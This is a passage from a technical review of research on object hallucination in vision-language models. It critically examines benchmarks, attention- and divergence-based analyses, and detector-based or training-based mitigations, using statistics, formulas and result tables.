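The reused photographs have the opposite effect. Each original photograph accounts for an average of 3.7 questions about absent objects, and a model's answers about the same photograph tend to be right or wrong together. In real tests that Miller examined, allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. With 3.7 questions per photograph, it could be up to √3.7, or about 1.9, times as large. At that upper limit, GPT-4o's gain would be only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance.

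The gains for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 are large enough to remain after any of these corrections, but gains of 0.2 or 0.3 points are not evidence of an effect. The researchers would need to publish how many answers changed for each photograph before readers could judge the gains in between.

The losses on companions are easier to distinguish from chance. Even with only 1,387 questions in each condition, eight of the nine losses are more than twice the standard error for independent samples. But the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine were tested on the same edited pictures. If the editing damaged some of the skis, every model would do worse.

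### What else the edit changes

A skier stands on the skis, so an editor that paints over the skier and a margin around the outline may well cover or redraw part of the skis. If a model then fails to detect them, it may have done so because the edit made them harder to see rather than because the skier was gone.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that editing could disrupt the companion objects. They respond that they used a strong editor, filtered the pictures by hand and checked them with CLIPScore. For this check, they cropped each picture to the painted area and measured how well it matched the names of the old and new objects. The score for the old object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the score for the new one rose from 20.6 to 27.5. This is good evidence that the new object, such as the bear, is recognisable, but it doesn't show that the skis are intact, because the check didn't score the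 companion objects. Running the same check on a crop of the skis before and after editing would have addressed the problem directly.

Damage can't explain the gains on absent objects in the same way, since there was no snowboard to damage. Missing labels might explain a little, because if COCO's annotators overlooked a tie that the person was wearing, painting over the person removes the tie and makes "no" the right answer. Such oversights affected only about 2% of POPE's plausible absent objects, so they could account for some of the smaller gains but not for Kimi-VL's 10 points.

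Another possibility is that models say "yes" less often about artificial pictures in general. That would lower accuracy on companions and raise it on absent objects, which is the pattern in the table. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, recreated POPE's photographs with an image generator. On the adversarial questions, the published scores imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B found 91% of the present objects in the real photographs and 79% in the generated ones. Its false reports hardly changed, from 31% to 30%. For Qwen-VL, objects found fell from 75% to 60%, while false reports rose by about a point. So artificial pictures could account for losses on companions, but probably not for large gains on absent objects. (The comparison is loose, because Gao and colleagues generated whole pictures with an older system, which may have failed to draw some of the objects.)

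The models' descriptions of the pictures also suggest that the edits have side effects. Xu and colleagues give the share of descriptions with an invented object for all 2,144 pictures and for the edited ones alone, which lets us calculate the share for the originals. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it was about 5% for the originals and 27% for the edited pictures. The share rose by 20 to 30 points for all seven open models. Xu and colleagues see this as a further effect of learned co-occurrence, yet the same edits made false reports less common when the models answered yes-or-no questions. A simpler explanation is that a model that calls the painted bear a dog is counted as inventing an object, as is a model that correctly mentions something the editor painted but the labels omit.

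### Replacing an object with another of its kind

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* includes a control that Causal-HalBench lacks. Besides swapping in objects that fit the scene to varying degrees, the researchers replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop. Six models had to name the object in a marked part of each picture. They were right about 80% of the time for both the original objects and the same-kind replacements, so the editing itself had little effect on accuracy.

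Accuracy fell to about 50% for replacement objects that suited the scene well and about 40% for those that suited it less. Only this difference of about 10 points reflects how well the object fits. The larger first drop may have occurred because the replacements came from a much longer list and were harder to name.

Adding visual noise gave clearer evidence. When the researchers covered the surroundings with noise, models got better at naming out-of-place objects, and heavier noise helped more. When moderate noise covered the object instead, models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the out-of-place ones, apparently because they guessed what would normally be there. In a separate collection of 1,136 unedited photographs of staged indoor scenes, accuracy also depended on how well the object fit its surroundings.

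These results are about naming an object that is present, so they apply most directly to the newcomers in Causal-HalBench. A researcher could use the same control for companions by replacing the skier with a different skier and asking about the skis. If accuracy fell as much as it did with the bear, the painting would be the cause.

### The size of the effect in ordinary photographs

Comparing unedited photographs avoids damage from editing. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 suggest up to 32 cues, or things that often appear with a given object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked COCO photographs by how clearly each cue was visible. The researchers compared the top 100 photographs in each ranking with the bottom 100, asking models about the object in three wordings. They did this separately for photographs with and without the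 object. The table shows averages across COCO's object categories, using the cue with the largest effect for each. The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026, come from a later revision of the paper.

| Model | Present object found, with cue | Without cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
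| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

The gaps range from 10.5 to 20.4 points for present objects and from 6.5 to 19.2 points for absent ones, much larger than most of the changes in Causal-HalBench. One reason is that a photograph with a road usually also shows pavements, cars and buildings, while Causal-HalBench replaces only one object. Another is that Hosseini and colleagues kept only the strongest cue for each object.

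Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates it. Suppose a model reports an absent object in 3% of photographs, whatever else they show. The difference in rates between two sets of 100 photographs then has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the largest of 20 such differences would be 4 or 5 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them larger than chance would produce, but the true effects are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table, especially for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing the cues on one half of the photographs and measuring the gaps on the other half would remove this bias.

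Photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. When the researchers measured false reports, they left out sports balls, keyboards and dining tables because COCO's annotators had missed so many of these objects, so the averages don't include the example of the ball at a ball game.

In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches that showed the object. Qwen2-VL-7B still reported the object in 35.3% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 15.1% of those without it. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the figures were 40.0% and 16.4%. The shape of the gap may reveal the object, as it may when the object is blacked out, but that would raise both rates and doesn't easily explain why they differ by more than 20 points in each model.

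### Videos with the same background

*No Place to Hide* (Huang and colleagues, June 2026) takes the opposite approach with video and tries to keep the setting fixed while the main subject changes. It introduces VidPair-Halluc, which has about 1,000 pairs of generated videos and 11,000 questions. A language model wrote short stories in three parts, each with a slot that different actions, objects or attributes could fill. An image generator drew the key frames, an editing model changed the foreground, and a video generator turned each part into a five-second clip. In one pair, an elderly person holds a different book in each video. Other pairs change the order of events. Annotators removed pairs whose backgrounds didn't match closely or whose foregrounds were unclear.

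The main score for yes-or-no questions combines two strict measures: the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair, and the share of videos for which it answers every question correctly. The table gives this score and the F1 for multiple-choice questions.

| | Yes-or-no, combined score | Multiple choice, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 78.9% |
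| GPT-5.4 | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.4% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.3% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| GLM-5 | 51.7% | 72.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 49.9% | 71.4% |

The best models scored about 10 points below people on the yes-or-no questions. The human score is also low, partly because one mistake can make a whole pair or video count as wrong, and perhaps also because some generated clips are unclear. A general tendency to answer "yes" had little effect. The models' share of "yes" answers ranged from 0.9 points below the correct share to 5.3 points above it, and people's was 4.4 points above it.

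Matching the backgrounds can rule out one shortcut, because a model that judged by the background alone would give the same answer for both videos and fail every pair in which the right answers differ. But the test is a weak measure of a co-occurrence prior, because the researchers didn't choose the pairs by how often things appear together, and they asked for stories in which every option would be natural. If a person in a kitchen might equally well open, close or wash a jar, the kitchen gives a model no reason to prefer one answer. So most of the errors are probably failures to recognise what is happening in the foreground. To test expectation, each pair would have to show a likely object in one video and an unlikely one in the other, in the same kitchen, such as eggs in one pan and tennis balls in the other.

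## Where in the model expectation overrides the picture

Changing an object's surroundings changes what models report, but this doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a ball in a picture of a ball game, and it answers "yes" when there is none. The vision encoder might have failed to register that the ball is missing. Or it might have registered this correctly, and the language model still answered "yes" because ball games usually have balls. A better encoder would fix only the first problem.

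*NoLan* (February 2026) argues for the second explanation. It supports this with two experiments on LLaVA-1.5, which use POPE's random questions about COCO photographs, and with a correction based on their results.

### What the vision encoder could detect

LLaVA-1.5 uses the image half of CLIP as its vision encoder. CLIP also has a text half, so the researchers could test the encoder without the language model. They turned each question that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly into a phrase such as "A photo of a ball" and measured how closely CLIP matched the phrase to the picture. A good match counted as "yes". CLIP was right on 83.0% of these questions, and the researchers conclude that the encoder can detect what the whole model gets wrong.

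However, most of those questions were about objects that LLaVA-1.5 had missed. The model's published precision (92.1%) and recall (72.8%) imply about 410 missed objects and only about 90 invented ones. CLIP's precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply the same split and also indicate how well CLIP did on each kind of question.

| LLaVA-1.5's error | Approximate number | CLIP right |
|---|---|---|
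| Missed an object that was present | 410 | 98% |
| Reported an object that was absent | 90 | 15% |

When LLaVA-1.5 reported an object that wasn't there, CLIP usually made the same mistake. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 82% on this set, almost as much as CLIP did. The experiment is good evidence that the language model can fail to report objects that the encoder detected, but not that the encoder represented the nonexistent objects as absent.

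It doesn't prove the opposite either. CLIP's answer counted as "yes" for about 96% of the questions, so the threshold for a good match must have been low. A higher threshold would have rejected more of the absent objects but also missed more of the present ones.

Even a perfect score from CLIP would not show that the information behind that score reaches LLaVA's language model in a usable form. CLIP compares the phrase with a single summary of the picture, while the language model receives separate numbers for each patch through a connecting network.

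Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, trained a simple classifier on the numbers computed in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model to predict whether the object in the question was present. The classifier could do so from layer 8 onwards, and the model's wrong "yes" was detectable by layer 12. So information about whether an object is present generally reaches the language model. But the model wrongly said "yes" to only about 260 of 4,500 absent objects, so a classifier could do well overall and still fail on those.

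### The answer with and without the picture

For the second experiment, the NoLan researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-7B each question twice, with the picture and without it. They compared the two sets of probabilities using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_{y} p_m(y) \log \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

Here *p_m*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* with the picture, and *p_u*(*y*) is its probability from the text alone. The divergence is 0 if the picture doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the picture changes them more. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% without the picture. The divergence is 0.49 if the picture raises this to 95%, but only 0.02 if the picture raises it to 60%.

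The average divergence was 1.20 for questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong. The researchers infer that language priors dominate the wrong answers. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5-13B counts seven dwarfs in a picture that shows Snow White with six, and it also answers seven without the picture.

The dwarfs are a clear case of a language prior, but the averages have another possible explanation. If the model can't make out an object, it will be unsure, and an unsure answer is close to a text-only answer that is itself a toss-up. The text-only answers were nearly that. They were right 47.6% of the time, with "yes" for 45% of the present objects and 50% of the absent ones. (Some must have been less even than this suggests, because the divergence from an exact 50–50 split can't exceed 0.69.)

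Uncertain answers are also more often wrong, especially here, because the model sampled its answers according to their probabilities. A model that gives "no" a probability of 60% will answer "yes" 40% of the time. Poor visual perception could therefore produce the low divergence even if expectation had no effect.

### Correcting for the text-only answer

The researchers' correction, also called NoLan, boosts whatever the picture made more likely and reduces whatever the text alone favoured. It works on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

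$$l_{\text{new}}(y) = l_m(y) + \alpha \, \bigl[\, l_m(y) - l_u(y) \,\bigr]$$

The logit with the picture is *l_m*, the logit without it is *l_u*, and α sets the strength. In the basic version, α is 1. For a question with only two possible answers, the formula then becomes

$$\text{new odds of "yes"} = \frac{(\text{odds with the picture})^2}{\text{odds without the picture}}$$

In an invented example, a model is asked "Is there a ball in the image?" It gives "yes" a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) with the picture and 80% (odds of 4) from the question alone. The new odds are 1.5² ÷ 4, or about 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The preferred answer changes to "no" because the model gave "yes" a lower probability with the picture than without it.

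A second version, NoLan-Plus, makes the correction stronger when the two sets of probabilities are more alike:

$$\alpha = 0.8 \left[ \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + 1 \right]$$

where γ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example, γ is about 0.1 and α about 1.6, and the probability of "yes" falls to 24%. The adjustment makes little difference in practice. At the average divergences the researchers report, α would be about 1.6 for wrong answers and 1.4 for right ones.

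### What the correction's success shows

NoLan-Plus, which subtracts the model's text-only answer, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 79.0% to 83.6%. The share of absent objects that the model reported as present fell from about 15% to 9%. The model also found more of the objects that were present, so the correction did more than make it cautious. These gains suggest that the text was causing the errors.

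However, that conclusion is based on a comparison with randomly drawn answers. Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on POPE's COCO questions and took its most probable answer each time, a method called greedy decoding. The table shows averages over POPE's three versions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Present objects found | Absent objects reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 72.8% | 10.0% | 81.4% |
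| Random draw with NoLan-Plus | 76.2% | 5.4% | 85.4% |
| Greedy, no correction | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Removing the randomness gave almost exactly the same improvement as removing the language prior. This may be because of how the formula works when the text alone gives an even split. The odds without the picture are then 1, and the correction squares the odds with the picture. A "yes" at 60% rises to 69%, so random sampling picks the preferred answer more often, but which answer is preferred never changes.

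The comparison comes from two papers whose prompts may differ, and it covers only one model. Bendre and colleagues tested three methods related to NoLan, but not NoLan itself. Each subtracts the answers that the model gives when it has a degraded picture, a misleading instruction or fewer useful visual tokens. None reliably distinguished false "yes" answers from true ones. The method that degrades the picture pushed 96.5% of the false ones further towards "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025) had already argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that such methods improve POPE scores by shifting all answers in one direction and by making decoding nearly greedy.

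The success of NoLan's correction is therefore little evidence of what caused the errors. A gain over greedy decoding would be better evidence, but it would point to a language prior rather than a co-occurrence prior, because removing the picture also removes the bat that would trigger a co-occurrence prior.

Descriptions are a partial exception, because the text-only run includes the words the model has already written. In one of NoLan's examples, a model describing a taxi invented a suitcase and a truck, and the correction removed them. The word "taxi" could have led the model to add both even without the picture. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a selected example.

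One possible source of a language prior is instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to answer questions about pictures. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B through this stage and found that the probability of the training answers rose almost as much without the picture as with it. They conclude that the model was learning to rely on text. It may also have been learning the style and format of the answers, which would raise both probabilities equally without necessarily making the model ignore pictures.

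### Planning from a written list

Researchers can rule out a misread picture as the cause of an error by replacing the picture with an accurate description. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners for household robots. Each model received a task and a written list of the objects in the room, and had to write the robot's goals. The researchers then took an object needed for the task off the list.

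| Model | Used the missing object, VirtualHome | Used the missing object, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 54.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 4.5% |

VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR are simulated homes. Tasks in BEHAVIOR tend to spell out each movement, while those in VirtualHome leave more for the model to fill in.

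Language models can supply a missing object even when there is no picture to misread. When Chakraborty and colleagues deleted both the washing machine and the soap from a laundry scene, models tended to put the washing machine in their plans but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to co-occurrence.

In many cases the instructions are a simpler explanation, because they name the missing object. In one example, the task is to place the books into a carton, but the list has no books. A model that writes "books inside carton" may only be translating the instruction, not reporting that any books are present.

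Naming a missing object in the instruction only partly explains why models mention it, at least for the stronger models. The researchers also added irrelevant objects to the tasks, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer" for a room without one. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o mentioned the added object only 3.5% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a missing object that the task required. Llama-3-8B mentioned the added object 60.5% of the time. Some tasks need objects that the instruction may not name, such as a computer and keyboard for writing an email. Error rates for those tasks alone would be better evidence of expectation.

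Chakraborty and colleagues also compared pictures with written lists in three multimodal models, using tasks whose text introduced an object that was not in the room. Llama-11B-Vision mentioned the absent object 46.9% of the time with a picture of the room, 41.5% with a list and 36.4% with both. In all three models, replacing the picture with a list removed only 5% to 12% of the errors, so misreading the picture was a minor cause of them.

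### The wording of the question

Khayatan and colleagues (April 2026) also think text is the main cause, but they blame the question more than what the model learned in training. Their test, HalluScope, has two halves of 3,000 photographs each. The table gives accuracy for three more models on the half built from COCO's labels. The last column is for questions like the one about the logo on the missing cap.

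| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible object taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |

Khayatan and colleagues argue from the first two columns that the models see well enough. They attribute the fall in the third column to learned co-occurrence and the further fall in the fourth to the wording of the question. If they are right, the wording can mislead a model more than the scene does.

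The two drops are hard to compare in size because guessing helps on a yes-or-no question but not on an open one. For InternVL3.5-8B, the first drop is larger, at 29 points against 23 for the second. Objects that look alike, such as a batting helmet and a cap, may also explain part of the first drop.

HalluScope has no questions that assume a random object is present, so it can't show whether a question's wording leads models to report absent objects on its own or together with the scene. PVFH-Bench's results with look-alikes suggest that the two act together.

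The rival explanations also overlap. If NoLan's method were used to ask "What logo appears on the baseball cap?" without the picture, the model would probably still name a logo. The answer would be counted as a language prior, even though the question prompted it by implying that the cap has a logo.

### The attention gap

Another way to look for the cause is to measure attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. If a model invents objects from expectation, attention to the picture should be lower at the words for those objects. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that attention averages are misleading, although they seem to confirm this prediction.

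Zohrabi and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the picture as it described 5,000 COCO photographs. Overall, the model attended more to the picture when naming real objects than when naming invented ones. But at most positions in the text, its attention to the picture was as high or higher for invented objects. Once the researchers accounted for both position and whether a mention was the first or a repeat, the difference largely disappeared.

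Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The model's attention to the picture falls as a description gets longer, and it is lower when an object is mentioned again. Invented objects tend to appear late and only once, while real ones appear earlier and often recur. The table uses hypothetical numbers for 100 mentions of each kind of object to show how these patterns can produce the reversal.

| Type of mention | Attention to the picture | Real objects | Invented objects |
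|---|---|---|---|
| Early, first | 30 | 48 | 20 |
| Early, repeated | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Late, first | 16 | 10 | 70 |
| Late, repeated | 8 | 30 | 10 |

Within each row, real and invented objects get the same attention, so whether an object is in the picture explains none of the differences between the averages. Overall, real objects average 20.8 and invented ones 18, because so many of the invented ones are mentioned late. Among early mentions alone, invented objects average more than real ones, 30 compared with 28. Among late mentions, they average 15 compared with 10, because most of the late real objects are repeats.

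This matters for detectors such as the Prelim Attention Score (PAS), which Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida introduced in *PAS*. It adds up the attention that an object's word gives to the earlier words of the answer:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} A_h(k, j)$$

Here *A_h*(*k*, *j*) is the attention from the object's word *k* to an earlier answer word *j*, and *H* is the number of attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights in one layer. A high score is supposed to mean that the model relied on its own text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of COCO images, an invented object scored higher than a real one in 84% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

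The sum isn't corrected for an object's position in the answer. If a word spread its attention evenly over 600 tokens of picture and question plus all the earlier words of the answer, those earlier words would get 3% of the attention after 20 words and 14% after 100. Objects mentioned later would therefore score higher whether or not they were in the picture.

Other results in the paper suggest that position matters. PAS uses the model's first layer, where attention to the question identified invented objects almost exactly as well as attention to the earlier answer (84.7% and 84.8% of pairs, averaged over three models). Hoang-Xuan and colleagues note that the two scores are linked because attention adds up to 1, but position could also account for both scores.

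They also measured this more directly, by replacing the picture with other photographs to see how much the score for the object's word depended on the original. The scores for invented objects depended on it less in 77% of pairs. This method avoids the problems of interpreting attention, but not the problem of position. In NoLan's measurements, the KL divergence between answers with and without the picture falls from 1.36 at the first word to 0.42 at the thirteenth, whatever the words are.

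PAS may still be a useful warning, because objects first mentioned late in a description are more likely to be invented, but a high score doesn't show why the model named the object. A Los Alamos news release, carried by Clark (2026) in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, presents PAS as a way to tell whether an output comes from the image or from the model's own text, and suggests eventual uses such as medical imaging. The main tests covered descriptions of everyday photographs by three models from 2023. PAS would always be zero for a one-word "yes" to "Is there a ball?", because the answer has no earlier words.

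HaloProbe's detector takes a word's position and repetition as explicit inputs, along with attention from individual layers and heads. When Zohrabi and colleagues used it to clean up LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 19.4% of them still had an invented object, averaged over three methods. That figure rose to 36.1% without position and repetition, and to 22.0% without the detailed attention data. So attention adds some information, but position and repetition contributed much more.

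### Errors carried from reasoning into answers

When a model reasons in writing, expectation can also override the picture through the text it writes. If the model writes that the boy is playing baseball and must have a ball, its answer can draw on that sentence instead of the picture. Ma, Suo and colleagues studied this mainly in R1-Onevision-7B, in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (March 2026). The rate of invented content in the model's chain of thought had a correlation above 0.96 with the rate in its answers. When it answered, less than 4% of its combined attention to the picture and the reasoning went to the picture.

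Ma and colleagues conclude that errors start in the reasoning and spread to the answer. The correlation fits this conclusion, but it would also appear if the model misread the picture once and repeated the mistake in both places. The low attention is also weak evidence, because answers come after a long stretch of reasoning. Deleting the ball from the reasoning and letting the model answer again would test the claim directly, much as Rohrbach and colleagues did with invented objects in captions.

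The researchers also used GPT-5 to label reasoning steps as either staying close to the picture or moving on by association, and three people checked the labels. The associative steps had about five times the rate of invented content. A co-occurrence prior would produce this pattern, but a step that mentions something absent may also look more associative to a labeler.

An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. For each candidate word *y*, Ma and colleagues computed a "visual entropy" from *p_i*(*y*), the probability of the word according to each of the *m* visual tokens:

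$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \log p_i(y)$$

They treated a high value as uncertainty about the image. In steps with a high value, they multiplied each word's probability by *e*^(−α*E*), which makes high-entropy words less likely. This cut R1-Onevision-7B's CHAIRs by 30%, so changing how the model writes these steps does reduce the errors. It is less clear that the method works by restoring attention to the picture, because a word that no visual token supports would have an entropy of 0 and escape the penalty.

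## What reduces the error and what it costs

If a model reports a ball that isn't there, a separate program can catch the error by looking for the ball. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method, SSAV, that does this after the model has finished its description. SSAV leaves the multimodal model unchanged and checks its words with OWL-ViT, an object detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase names.

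### Checking each object in a finished description

In one of their examples, a model describing a baseball game wrote that a player was preparing to catch a ball, although no ball was visible. SSAV removed the ball and kept the players, the bat and the gloves. It works in four steps:

1. A program matches the words of the description against a fixed list of objects and synonyms. Each match is a claim to check.
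2. The detector searches the picture four times with slightly different phrases, such as "sports ball" and "a photo of sports ball". Each search returns boxes around parts of the picture, with scores from 0 to 1.
3. SSAV combines the scores with a measure of how well the four searches agree on a location.
4. If the result is below a threshold, editing rules delete the phrase that names the object, or neutralise it if a deletion would break the sentence.

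The combined score is

$$S = \sqrt{s \times (\rho \, u \, d)}$$

Here *s* is the average of the best score from each search, and ρ is the share of searches whose best boxes overlap in one group. *u* measures how closely those boxes overlap, and *d* measures how clearly each best box outscores the second-best (0.5 is a tie).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all four searches for a glove find the same spot, with *s* = 0.5, ρ = 1, *u* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8. The glove's score is 0.6. The searches for a ball find a cap, a base, a shoe and a patch of chalk, with an average score of 0.2. Then ρ is 1/4, *u* is 1/4 (SSAV's fixed value for a lone box) and *d* is 0.5, so the ball's score is about 0.08. Any threshold between the two scores keeps the glove and removes the ball.

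The table shows the results on 500 COCO photographs.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object (CHAIRs) | Object mentions that were invented (CHAIRi) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 32.8% | 13.8% → 8.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.0% → 36.0% | 17.3% → 10.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 32.0% → 19.4% | 9.2% → 6.0% |

Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs only to 43.4%, so SSAV's choice of which objects to delete is much better than chance. Using the average score alone gave 33.0%, so the agreement on location adds little. The whole check made LLaVA about 16% slower.

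### How many real objects SSAV loses

After filtering, LLaVA's descriptions had a recall of 75.7%, meaning they mentioned that share of the objects in the photographs. Ren and colleagues don't give the recall for the unfiltered descriptions. On other sets of 500 COCO photographs, *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) reports a recall of 80.5% for the same model, and *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) reports 80.1%. Filtering therefore probably lowers recall by around 5 percentage points.

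The number of rejected claims suggests a larger loss, but the editing rules may have left many rejected objects in the text. Of 1,531 claims with clear labels, 373 were inventions, and SSAV rejected 464. Since 164 of the 500 descriptions still contained an invention afterwards, SSAV can have removed at most about 209 inventions. If SSAV removed every object it rejected, the other 255 rejections would have removed real objects, 22% of the 1,158 that LLaVA had named. A loss that large doesn't fit a recall of 75.7%, because LLaVA would have had to name 97% of all the objects beforehand.

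The cost is clearer on POPE, where SSAV raises or lowers the model's log-odds of "yes" according to *S*. The published accuracy and F1, averaged over three image collections, imply these rates:

| | Present objects found | Random absent objects reported | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90% | 9% | 21% | 31% |
| With SSAV | 80% | 3% | 7% | 14% |

SSAV more than halved the false reports of plausible objects, but it also doubled the share of real objects that the model missed. Much of the change could come from a stricter threshold for reporting objects. Under the signal detection model used above for ORIC, LLaVA alone would report about 17% of the adversarial objects if its threshold were strict enough that it found only 80% of the present ones. With SSAV, it reported 14%.

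Ren and colleagues acknowledge that small, half-hidden and repeated objects can cause problems. In a picture of a café, each of the four searches might pick a different real chair, and their disagreement would count as evidence that there is no chair. A detector's failure to find something can also be weak evidence that it is absent, as it was for the missing parts in MissingBench-Verified.

### Using a detector while the model writes

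Deleting a phrase after the model has finished a description doesn't change the later text that the phrase influenced. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a description made the model less likely to invent objects in later sentences and more likely to mention real ones.

Causal Object-Aware Decoding (COAD), from February 2026, uses a detector from the start. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, run the detector once on the picture, which gives a probability for each kind of object. They fine-tuned a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B to take these probabilities as an extra input. To choose each word *y*, COAD combines the logits (raw scores) of the copy and the original:

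$$l_{\text{new}}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\, l_{\text{copy}}(y) - \alpha\, l_{\text{original}}(y)$$

For descriptions, α is 1.5. Suppose the original gives "fork" a logit of 3 and "tray" a logit of 2, while the copy, which has the detector's low probability for a fork, gives them logits of 1 and 2. The formula then produces new logits of −2 for "fork" and 2 for "tray". Like NoLan's correction, it exaggerates the difference between two runs, but here the difference comes from the detector's evidence.

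For one photograph, the detector gave a probability of 18% for a knife and 9% for a fork. LLaVA described a person cutting a pizza with a knife and fork, while COAD's description mentioned neither utensil.

The "causal" part of COAD concerns the words already written. Writing "knife" might make a model believe that there is also a fork. Tan and colleagues treat the earlier text *x* as fixed from outside, as Causal-HalBench does with the picture, so that it carries no information about the objects *z* in the image *I*:

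$$P(z \mid I, \text{do}(x)) = P(z \mid I)$$

The estimate of which objects are present comes from a detector that doesn't take the text as input. Both copies of LLaVA still use the text to predict the next word, so "knife" can still make "fork" more likely because the two words often appear together.

To test which objects LLaVA treats as present, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. For a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench, the classifier gave "bench" a high probability at some of the visual tokens, and again where LLaVA wrote "benches". LLaVA processes the visual tokens before any text, so its own words can't have caused the high probability there. This supports using a detector more than it supports blocking the influence of the text. But it is only one example, and the classifier had learned to predict which objects LLaVA would mention,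 which is not quite the same as which objects it treats as present.

COAD lowered CHAIRs from 29.6% to 5.3% and CHAIRi from 9.9% to 3.4%. The fine-tuned copy alone reached a CHAIRs of 10.8%, and a version without the detector's probabilities reached 18.1%, so both the detector and the formula helped. Tan and colleagues don't report the descriptions' recall. COAD's caption is the shorter one in all nine pairs of short captions they print, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects.

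COAD had a much smaller effect on POPE, with α set to 0.1. On adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.8%. The model falsely reported 28% of absent objects, down from 31%, and found 87.5% of present objects, down from 88.8%. With COAD, the model also generates text at less than half its original speed on one graphics processor.

### Training on absent objects

Training can also teach a model when to answer "no". For the 2026 version of ORIC, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions built the same way as the test's, but from different photographs. Half were about unexpected objects that were present, and half were about plausible objects that were absent.

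The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning. Each answer earned one point for being right and one for following the required format, and training then favoured the answers that scored above the group's average:

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers correctly say there is no ball, and all eight follow the format, those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

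After training, the model reported 10.2% of ORIC's plausible absent objects, down from 15.3%. It also found slightly more of the objects that were present but unexpected, 75.9% compared with 74.6%. A stricter threshold alone would have lowered both figures, so the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones (*d′* rose from 1.68 to about 1.98).

The evidence that this carries over to other tests is weak. F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on questions from AMBER, which cover objects, attributes and relations. It barely changed, from 69.4 to 69.8, on HallusionBench, which uses figures and visual illusions. Li and colleagues used only 200 questions from each, so the gain on AMBER amounts to about six answers. They also didn't train a second model on 600 ordinary questions, which would have shown whether the plausible absent objects mattered.

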